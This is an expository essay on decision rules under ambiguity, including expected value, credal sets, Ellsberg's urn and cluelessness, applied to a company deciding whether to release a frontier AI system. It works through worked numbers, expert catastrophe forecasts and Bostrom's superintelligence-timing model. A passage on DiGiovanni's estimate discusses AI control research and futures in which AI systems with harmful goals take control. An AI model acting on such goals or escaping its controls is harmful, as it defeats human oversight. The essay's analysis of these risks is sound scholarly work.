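# Justifying the Development of a Technology When the Sign of Its Net Impact Is Deeply Uncertain

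## The decision and the terms it needs

A company has trained a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, and must decide whether to release it. The system might speed up medical research and make millions of people more productive. It might also help someone carry out an attack that kills a great many people, or act in ways its makers cannot stop. The company has its own test results and the opinions of outside experts, who disagree. There have been too few similar releases to estimate how often such systems turn out to be dangerous.

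Developers of other new technologies have been in the same position. Can going ahead be rational when the evidence does not show whether the result will be good or bad? Could the developer justify the choice to the people who would bear the harm? Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, have proposed several rules for such cases. Three of them, expected value on a single best guess, maximality and Gamma-maximin, can lead to different conclusions about the same release. Explaining why requires a few terms.

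### Net impact and the baseline

The net impact of a technology is the total value of what follows from developing or releasing it, minus the value of what would have followed otherwise (the baseline). The sign of net impact is positive if things go better with the technology and negative if they go worse. For a developer's decision, the baseline is what happens if that developer does not go ahead.

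The baseline is how the world would develop if the company withheld its system. Rivals might release similar systems, legislatures might act, and customers would go on using older models. The company may be nearly as unsure about this baseline as about the effects of releasing the system.

A technology's total effect can differ in sign from one developer's contribution to it. The total effect of frontier AI is measured against a world in which nobody builds it, while a company's decision to release a system concerns only that company's contribution. Suppose that frontier AI would leave the world 1,000 units of value worse off without this company's involvement than if nobody had built it, but only 990 units worse off if the company took part, because rivals would copy its safeguards. The company's contribution would then be +10, although the total effect would be negative either way. Conversely,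 a hasty release can do harm even if the technology is a great benefit overall.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard view that a rational person's credences are single numbers that obey the laws of probability. For instance, if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. A credence given by a single number is called precise.

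Expected value combines credences with what is at stake. Let *s* stand for a way the world might be, *P*(*s*) for its probability, and *f*(*s*) for the value of option *f* if the world is that way. Then

E_P(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *f*(*s*),

the average value of the option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under *P*. A bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs 4 if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The values sit on a scale where every unit counts the same, so a loss of 900 is exactly nine times as bad as a gain of 100 is good.

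### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The formula needs a probability for every state of the world, and in 1921 two economists separately argued that people often have none. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. For example, a fire insurer can estimate how many houses in a thousand will burn without knowing which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique." The first release of a new kind of AI system seems to fit that description.

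Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, denied that every probability has a number, or even that any two probabilities can be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes thought, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and a walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Keynes also argued that insurers can quote a figure for a risk without knowing its probability. In August 1912 Lloyd's of London quoted 60 percent to insure against Woodrow Wilson's winning the US presidency, 30 percent against Taft's and 20 percent against Roosevelt's. The rates add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was sure of a 10 percent profit whoever won. The broker needed only to set each premium above the probable risk. Similar caution seems right when an expert offers a percentage for an AI catastrophe,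 because the figure may be sincere and useful without being determined by the evidence. In a later article, *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) listed "the obsolescence of a new invention" among matters for which no one can calculate a probability.

Much of what Knight called uncertainty is now called ambiguity, the state in which the evidence does not single out one probability. Ambiguity comes in degrees. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that a probability known to lie between 1.99 and 2 percent is close to an ordinary risk, while one known only to lie between 1 and 99 percent is close to having no probability at all.

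Unawareness, a separate problem, is not having conceived of some of the possibilities that matter to a decision. People may be unable to say what kinds of harm a technology could do, let alone how likely each one is. A developer of frontier AI probably faces both unawareness and ambiguity, and better probability estimates for the harms it has already thought of would not remove the unawareness.

### Ellsberg's urn

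Knight did not think the distinction should change how anyone acts in a single case. He thought that someone who had to bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls would have to treat the two colors as equally likely. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices that are evidence against this view.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

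| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. The appeal of I and IV is that their probabilities of winning are known, exactly 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV, whereas the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for II and from 1/3 to 1 for III.

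No single probability distribution fits these choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the player's credences in red, black and yellow. If the player maximizes expected value, preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*, and preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. These conditions contradict each other whatever the size of the prize.

The choices also violate the "sure-thing principle," which the statistician L. J. Savage had made central to the theory of rational choice. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets III and IV. Under the principle, the yellow column should therefore make no difference, and anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after being shown the conflict. Avoiding the worst outcome cannot by itself explain those choices, since all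 four bets have the same worst outcome and the same best one.

Researchers dispute how common the pattern is. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 urn experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects avoided the ambiguous bets. When its own participants graded how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, only 6.4 percent showed any such aversion, though the simpler task may explain part of the difference. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with maximizing expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known, with large differences between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Al-Najjar and Weinstein with a possible explanation for the aversion, which is that players may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. A model with precise probabilities can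 accommodate that suspicion.

None of this affects the algebra, but it makes the urn weak evidence about how most people choose. Even if most people did choose this way, that alone would not show that the choices are rational. The player's state of information is the more useful part of the example for a release decision. Ellsberg placed it between risk and complete ignorance, because the player can rule out many distributions but cannot narrow the rest down to one. Ellsberg expected the same state of information in research and development, and noted that ambiguity can stay high even when information is plentiful, if the information is unreliable or the experts disagree.

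### Credal sets and lower expectations

One way to represent such a state is with a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that an agent's evidence allows (some philosophers call it a "representor"). For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3, black *x* and yellow 2/3 − *x*, with *x* anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion.

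An option now has one expected value for each distribution in the set. Writing *C* for the credal set, its lower expectation is the smallest of these values and its upper expectation is the largest:

L(*f*) = min E_P(*f*) over all *P* in *C*

U(*f*) = max E_P(*f*) over all *P* in *C*

In the urn example, bet I has an expected value of $33.33 on every admissible distribution, so its lower and upper expectations coincide. The expected value of bet II ranges from $0 to $66.67, and that of bet III from $33.33 to $100. Bet IV has an expected value of $66.67 on every distribution. In both pairs, the bet people usually pick has the greater lower expectation.

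Ordinary risk is the case where the credal set contains a single probability distribution. If the evidence rules out no distribution, an option's lower expectation is the value of its worst outcome.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) shows what can go wrong when an analyst picks one probability from a wide credal set. In the paper's example, a coin's probability of landing heads is known only to lie between 0.28 and 0.70, and the analyst must choose one of six bets. The bet with the highest expected value changes when the probability of heads passes 0.4, and again when it passes 2/3. Both points lie inside the interval, so an analyst who picks a probability without evidence for it has in effect chosen the bet as well.

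### The release example

The company's decision has the same structure. Let *p* be the probability that its system is dangerous. The evidence shows only that *p* lies between 0.02 and 0.25, so the credal set contains one distribution for each value of *p* in that interval. The company can release the system to everyone (full release), release it only to a small group of vetted users (limited release), or withhold it. Limited release brings less benefit than full release and exposes fewer people to harm.

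Values are net of the baseline, so withholding is worth 0 by definition. Full release is worth +100 if the system is safe and −900 if it is dangerous. Limited release is worth +30 or −200. Whether the system is dangerous does not depend on how the company releases it, so the same *p* applies to both options:

Full release: 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1000*p*

Limited release: 30(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 30 − 230*p*

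The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the value of a real release on a scale like this, and a real developer would be unsure of the payoffs as well as *p*. The example also leaves out unawareness, because it lists every outcome in advance.

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.02 | at *p* = 0.10 | at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 80 | 0 | −150 |
| Limited release | 25.4 | 7 | −27.5 |
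| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of each kind of release falls as *p* rises, so its upper expectation is in the column for 0.02 and its lower expectation is in the column for 0.25. Full release has a positive expected value, and so is better on average than withholding, only when *p* is below 0.10. For limited release the threshold is about 0.13. Both thresholds are inside the interval, so the evidence does not settle whether either kind of release is better in expectation than withholding.

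The sign of an option's expected value can differ from the likely sign of its net impact. Full release has a positive net impact if the system is safe, and the credence that it is safe lies between 0.75 and 0.98, so full release will probably do more good than harm on every admissible distribution. Its expected value can still be as low as −150, because the possible loss is nine times the possible gain. A developer could therefore be right that the system is "very likely to be beneficial" without having shown that releasing it is a good bet.

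The expected value of full release ranges from −150 to 80, and that of limited release from −27.5 to 25.4. Both depend on the same *p* and are lowest at *p* = 0.25 and highest at *p* = 0.02, so one expected value cannot be at its lowest while the other is at its highest. Reading the ranges separately can therefore mislead, and comparing the options properly means comparing them on each admissible distribution in turn.

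## When credence in net benefit is ambiguous

A developer who thinks that a release "could go either way" may have a precise credence that its net impact will be positive, or an ambiguous one. A credence of 0.5 is as precise as a credence of 0.9. To someone with a credence of 0.5, a ticket that pays $100 if the impact is positive is worth $50, so they should buy it at $49 and refuse it at $51. If their credence is ambiguous and runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the ticket's expected value ranges from $30 to $70, and no price between those figures is clearly a bargain or clearly too high.

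A credence of 0.5 does not make release and withholding equally good. In the release example, they tie when the probability of danger, *p*, is 0.10.

### The sweetening test

Suppose a small improvement adds 10 to the value of full release, whether the system is safe or dangerous. The expected value of full release is now 110 − 1000*p*. A developer with a precise credence of 0.10 was indifferent before and now prefers release by 10 units, and any positive bonus would have been enough to make them prefer it.

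The bonus does not settle the choice for a developer whose credal set runs from 0.02 to 0.25. With the bonus, the expected value of full release ranges from −140 to 90 and changes sign at *p* = 0.11, well inside the interval. It would take a bonus of 150 for full release to do at least as well as withholding on every admissible distribution, and a penalty of 80 for it to do no better on any of them.

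Evidence can take the place of the bonus. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni imagines someone who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This person gives a little weight to an open letter calling for a pause, which has nearly 34,000 signatures. If the count rose to 40,000, someone who had thought a pause exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it would have to start favoring the pause, but someone with an ambiguous credence would shift every distribution in the credal set slightly and might still have no answer.

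The test distinguishes ambiguity only from indifference. A developer with a precise credence of 0.12 would also keep withholding after the bonus, because release would still be worth −10. Hesitation is also weak evidence of ambiguity, since a person may have a precise credence but be bad at introspecting it. Whether anyone *ought* to have an ambiguous credence depends on what the evidence supports.

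### Ignorance that cancels and reasons that do not

Every act has consequences that nobody can foresee, so we should hope that in some cases this does not matter. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. A few seconds' delay alters other people's journeys and eventually which children they conceive, so everything those children do depends on the act. These effects will almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old lady, and they are very unlikely to actually cancel out. In a random walk with equally likely steps up and down, for example, the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

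The unforeseeable effects of helping someone cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is one in which not helping does. The two deserve equal credence, so together they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

That conclusion relies on a principle of indifference, under which a person with no more evidence for one possibility than for another should give them equal credence. The principle is inconsistent without restrictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single color could divide the possibilities into red and not red, giving red a credence of 1/2, or into *n* colors, giving it 1/*n*. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians use some version of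 it whenever they start from a "flat" prior. It applies about as clearly as it could to two stories that mirror each other exactly.

What Greaves calls complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. Here there are specific reasons to think that one option's indirect effects will tend to be better, other specific reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Preventing child deaths changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be a good thing and serious arguments that it would be a bad one. The two sets of arguments are not mirror images, so no plausible principle of indifference requires equal credence in their conclusions. (Andreas Mogensen has since applied the rule of maximality to the same charity.)

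A frontier AI release involves both kinds of ignorance. Releasing the system at noon instead of one o'clock will change who meets whom and which children are born, and the developer can ignore that. The developer cannot ignore the system's effect on computer security in the same way. The release might help defenders find flaws in their software, and it might help attackers exploit them first. Different evidence supports each possibility, so the developer cannot assume that the two cancel out.

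Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. People choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also face opposing reasons that they cannot weigh against each other, and most of them manage without much distress. Greaves suggests that the discomfort people feel about larger decisions is either misplaced or has some other source. This seems a fair doubt about the psychology, but it weakens the claim about evidence less, because people can be calm about a choice that their evidence leaves open.

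### From evidence to a set of probabilities

The argument for credal sets has two premises, that evidence can fail to determine a probability and that a credence should be no more definite than the evidence for it. If both are true, a rational credence should sometimes be a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

Someone could deny the first premise by holding that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability, even if nobody can work out what it is. Although this view is difficult to refute, it is hard to believe in the company's case, where it implies that a few test results and some conflicting expert opinions support, say, 0.083 for *p* rather than 0.084.

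The second premise is more contested. As Greaves notes, a Bayesian who thinks credences must always be precise can accept that the evidence doesn't single one out and conclude that several are permissible. Two companies with identical test results could then hold credences of 0.08 and 0.12 without either being irrational. The first would calculate an expected value of 20 for full release and go ahead, while the second would calculate −20 and withhold, a difference that nothing in the evidence explains.

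The permissive Bayesian can answer that people have to act on something and that reasonable people differ. That answer seems fairly good when the person choosing bears the risk. It is less satisfying when other people bear the risk and ask why the company used 0.08, because any reason the company could give would have supported 0.12 equally well.

A reader could accept both premises and still ask why a set of distributions is the right way to represent credences. DiGiovanni points to a result by the philosopher Richard Bradley about comparative judgments, such as "rain is more likely than snow." If a person's judgments are complete, meaning that the person ranks every pair of propositions, and they meet a few other conditions such as transitivity, a single probability distribution represents them. Without completeness, but with one further coherence condition, a set of distributions represents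 them. The company in the release example has incomplete judgments. Its credence that the system is safe runs from 0.75 to 0.98, so it cannot rank "the system is safe" against "a fair coin will land heads at least once in three tosses," which has a probability of 0.875.

### What forecasters expect from AI

How precise a probability does the evidence about frontier AI support? Some of the most careful recent figures come from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel. In May and June 2026 the organizers asked it about catastrophes in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. They published the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A few weeks later they asked about benefits, for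 the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Both sets of questions described different rates of AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
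| Probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. Rapid progress thus raises both the probability of catastrophe and the expected benefits. The overall probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely rapid progress is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a 14 percent chance of rapid progress would put the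 risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 3 percent, and a 50 percent chance would put it at 6 percent.

Other groups have given quite different numbers. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average in March 2026, with about 3 points of that due to AI. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, so a minority must have answered far above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to the self-selected audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5 percent.

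Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 percent (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures.

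The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5 percent of the experts on the panel expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. This share of respondents doesn't show how confident those experts were. They could all hold a credence of 0.9 in a good outcome, or their credences could vary widely.

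The figures vary partly because the questions concern different outcomes over different periods. None is about the net impact of one company's decision to release one system, so none of the figures can be used directly as *p*.

### Why disagreement is not yet ambiguity

Experts who disagree may each have a precise credence. A wide forecast does not show otherwise, because an expert who thinks a quantity could fall almost anywhere can still have one exact, very spread-out distribution for it. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent may be a credal set or a rough report of a single number.

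The company has to form its own credence from the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts *p* at 0.02 and another puts it at 0.25. If the company has good reason to trust them equally, it can average the two to get a precise credence of 0.135, which makes full release worth −35. Its credence is ambiguous when it does not know how much to trust each expert. Let *w* be the weight on the more pessimistic expert, so that *p* = 0.02 + 0.23*w*. If the evidence about their track records shows only that *w* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the expected value of full release ranges from 34 to −58. If it shows that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the range is −12 to −58, and the company knows that withholding is better in expectation even though the experts disagree as much as before.

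Disagreement may also reflect differences in what the experts have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. The company could reasonably discount an opinion formed without the relevant arguments, but people who seek out those arguments may have been worried to begin with. Field's finding therefore gives the company a reason to adjust the weights it gives the experts' opinions, but doesn't establish how large the adjustment should be.

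### Unawareness

The release example leaves out unawareness. In a later series of essays, DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the ambiguity of real decisions much worse. People can think about the long-term future only in broad categories, such as "AI systems take control from humans," and each category covers possible worlds of very different value. Other possibilities fall outside these categories because nobody has thought of them.

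DiGiovanni argues that unimagined possibilities may not cancel out as the indirect effects of helping someone across the road do, because people do not come across possibilities at random. They notice what interests them and what their colleagues are discussing, so the possibilities they have missed may lean toward one side, and they do not know which.

DiGiovanni works through an estimate for AI control, a research program that aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems even if those systems have harmful goals. In one version, the program lowers the probability of a future run by such systems by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point, of one run by malevolent humans by 0.1 points, and of all other futures by 0.9 points. DiGiovanni values these futures at 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0. The program's net effect is then

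(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the value of the future run by benevolent humans falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and everything else stays the same, the net effect is −0.0122.

DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses. Many readers will reject the second calculation because it makes a future run by benevolent humans worse than one run by AI systems with harmful goals. But the sign can change without that assumption. In another pair of estimates, the program lowers the probability of an AI takeover by half a percentage point in the first and raises it by the same amount in the second, perhaps because companies with better safeguards become complacent. This changes the net effect from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

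This problem matters more the further ahead the developer looks. DiGiovanni accepts that people can reliably judge whether a sandwich is safe to eat, because they understand how food affects them and have a long record of getting it right. Whether a company's system will help people carry out cyberattacks next year is much harder to judge, but still easier than the system's net impact, which is the total value of everything that follows from it over the whole future.

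### Arbitrary bounds

Anyone who finds a credence of 0.10 arbitrary can object that the endpoints 0.02 and 0.25 are arbitrary too, and DiGiovanni concedes this. Because the evidence is vague, any exact interval adds precision that the evidence doesn't support, though less than a single number does.

The release example only partly supports this. Narrowing the interval to 0.04–0.20 still leaves the sign of full release's expected value unsettled, while moving a point estimate from 0.09 to 0.11 reverses the verdict. But an interval can be just as sensitive if one of its ends is near 0.10. Full release is better than withholding on every admissible distribution if the upper bound is 0.099, but not if it is 0.101.

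Lewis makes this objection in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. People have only a vague sense of which distributions belong in their credal sets, and adding a single one can block a comparison on which all the others agree. Defenders of credal sets do not have a full answer. At best, a developer can vary the bounds and see whether the conclusion changes, which is much the same check that a careful user of point estimates would make.

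### Precise but fragile credences

Lewis thinks that credences about such matters should be precise but *fragile*, meaning that they would probably change a lot with further thought. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is resilient because more thought would not change it, whereas a credence of 0.5 that economic growth is good for the distant future might change a lot after a week's study. On this view, complex cluelessness is distinctive because investigation is likely to help. Someone who has no time to investigate should go with their best guess.

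Lewis's main evidence is the record of short-term political forecasting. In December 2017, asked whether another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, Lewis answered 10 percent after almost no research. None did. Lewis's Brier score, a measure of squared error on which 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50 percent earns 0.5, was 0.02. Over a range of questions Lewis averaged about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. People with credal sets wide enough to cover their ignorance would have found no reason to take many bets that were in fact good ones. (Adam Elga makes a separate argument from a pair of bets.)

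In reply, DiGiovanni points out that having an imprecise credence is different from picking a number at random, so the fact that forecasters beat chance does not by itself show that credences should be precise. Quick guesses about politics have been informative, but guesses about the effects of an unprecedented technology may be less so, and forecasters cannot check their scores on outcomes that are decades away. Uncertainties about several factors can also combine into much greater uncertainty about an expected value.

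Lewis seems right about questions that resemble ones forecasters have already answered and been scored on, which may include some of the near-term harms from a release. Applying the argument to long-run effects means extending forecasters' record to a very different kind of question, and it is unclear how far that can be done. A credence could also be ambiguous without being fragile, if opposed reasons still could not be weighed after years of study. Lewis would still recommend the best guess in that case, and defenders of credal sets would deny that the evidence supports it.

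### Chances and coins

Roger White, a philosopher who rejects imprecise credences, argued that their defenders are committed to an extreme rule. Under it, someone who does not know the objective chance of an event should have a credence that spans every chance the evidence leaves open. For a coin of unknown bias, the credence would span the whole range from 0 to 1.

Such a credence may never narrow. Lewis explains that, for any sequence of heads and tails and any probability, the credal set contains a prior resistant enough to the evidence to end up at that probability. The rule gives an even worse result in the release example, because the system already is or is not dangerous. The chance is therefore already 1 or 0, and the company's credence would have to range from 0 to 1 regardless of its test results.

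James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, answered White's rule with a counterexample. In a simple version, someone draws a coin at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half land heads 10 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether the drawn coin's chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.1, but the drawer's credence in heads should be exactly 0.5, because the drawer knows how the coin was selected. Evidence can therefore determine a precise credence without revealing the chance, so a defender of credal sets can reject White's rule.

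Rejecting the rule also makes learning possible. Suppose the credal set contains only opinions equivalent to having already seen two imaginary tosses, ranging from two tails to two heads. Before any real tosses, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, it ranges from 60/102 to 62/102, or about 0.59 to 0.61. Lewis thinks it ad hoc to exclude stubborn opinions merely because they are stubborn. A defender can reply that an opinion that hardly changes after 100 tosses needs supporting evidence, and here there is none. That reply is convincing for coins but leaves much unsettled for frontier AI, because the relevant evidence is thin and people disagree about how strongly it should change anyone's opinion.

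### Weighting the probabilities

The remaining objection is that few people regard every probability in their credal sets as equally plausible. Lewis observes that someone who thinks the probability of rain could be 0.05 or 0.7 usually finds one figure more reasonable than the other. Averaging the figures, weighted by their plausibility, would turn the set back into a single number.

DiGiovanni replies that the weights raise the same problem. If the evidence does not determine *p*, it may not determine how plausible each value of *p* is either, and an intuition about the weights is one more piece of evidence to assess.

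Giving every value equal weight does not avoid the difficulty, because two weightings that both look neutral can lead to opposite decisions. If the company spreads its weight evenly over *p* from 0.02 to 0.25, the average is 0.135 and full release is worth −35. But the company could as reasonably spread its weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.02 and 0.04 as between 0.10 and 0.20. The average is then (0.25 − 0.02) ÷ ln(0.25 ÷ 0.02), or about 0.091, and full release is worth about +9.

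The objection does succeed when there are independent grounds for the weights. Joyce's bag contains equal numbers of the two kinds of coin, which justifies a credence of 0.5. A long record of similar releases, showing what share proved dangerous, would likewise justify a value for *p*.

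## Acting on a single best guess

One response to ambiguity is to settle on a single probability, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value. People who recommend this may think only that a decision requires a single number, not that the evidence supports exactly one.

If the company uses a single value for *p*, the probability that the system is dangerous, it can always compare any two options in the release example. Full release and limited release are equally good when 100 − 1000*p* = 30 − 230*p*, which gives *p* = 70/770, or about 0.091. Full release is best below that value, limited release is best between that value and about 0.130, and withholding is best above 0.130.

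Acting on a best guess also lets a company use all its evidence. A company whose best guess is 0.135 will withhold, but if a reassuring test lowers the guess to 0.125, limited release becomes worth 1.25 and the company should go ahead with it. A rule based only on the worst admissible distribution makes no use of what the company knows about the others.

A third argument is that a company that refuses to choose a number still acts as if it had chosen one. If the company cannot make up its mind, the system stays on its servers, just as if it had decided to withhold. Withholding has the highest expected value only when *p* is above 0.130, so a company that withholds is acting as if it believed *p* were that high. The argument seems right about the consequences of indecision, but it doesn't show that the company needs a number. The company might withhold for some other reason, such as a principle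 against imposing grave risks on people who have not agreed to them.

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* gives the best-known argument for precise credences, which uses a pair of bets. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) gives a version about rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather.

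If *c* is a bettor's credence in rain, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*c* dollars, which is positive when *c* is below 0.6, and bet B has an expected value of 25*c* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *c* is above 0.4. At least one bet has a positive expected value for every *c*, so someone who maximizes expected value with a precise credence will never turn down both. Someone whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 might turn down bet A as if *c* were 0.8, then turn down bet B as if *c* were 0.1. Each refusal is reasonable on some admissible distribution, but taking both bets would have guaranteed a gain of $5.

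The argument works well against people who take each decision separately and use whatever probability they like each time, but it does not help anyone choose the probability. A bettor who sticks to 0.1 and one who sticks to 0.8 both avoid the mistake, and so would a company that stuck to any value of *p*.

### Bostrom's case for launching

Two recent models show what the method implies for AI much more powerful than today's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would serve the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and if nothing changes, everyone now living will probably die within decades. Bostrom therefore compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

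In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

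(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Someone who faces a constant annual risk *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years, so those years are worth *q*/*m*. Launching is better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or equivalently if

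*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The threshold depends heavily on what success would bring. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those years were also twice as good, it would be about 67 percent. In some versions of the model, Bostrom also discounts the future, counting each year as worth 3 percent less than the one before. The 40 years are then worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years about 33, so the threshold falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

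Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at *x*₀ and safety research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *x*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but some people die before it happens. In Bostrom's model, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

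*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*x*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. In other words, developers should launch as soon as the remaining risk is no more than (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The formula gives these delays, without discounting:

| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
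| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk starts at 50 percent, the longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment, a policy summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Later versions let test results determine the length of the pause. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, such as by moving development to less careful countries, and that the analysis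 does not by itself support any particular policy.

### A planner for all of humanity

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long a planner should run the AI depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

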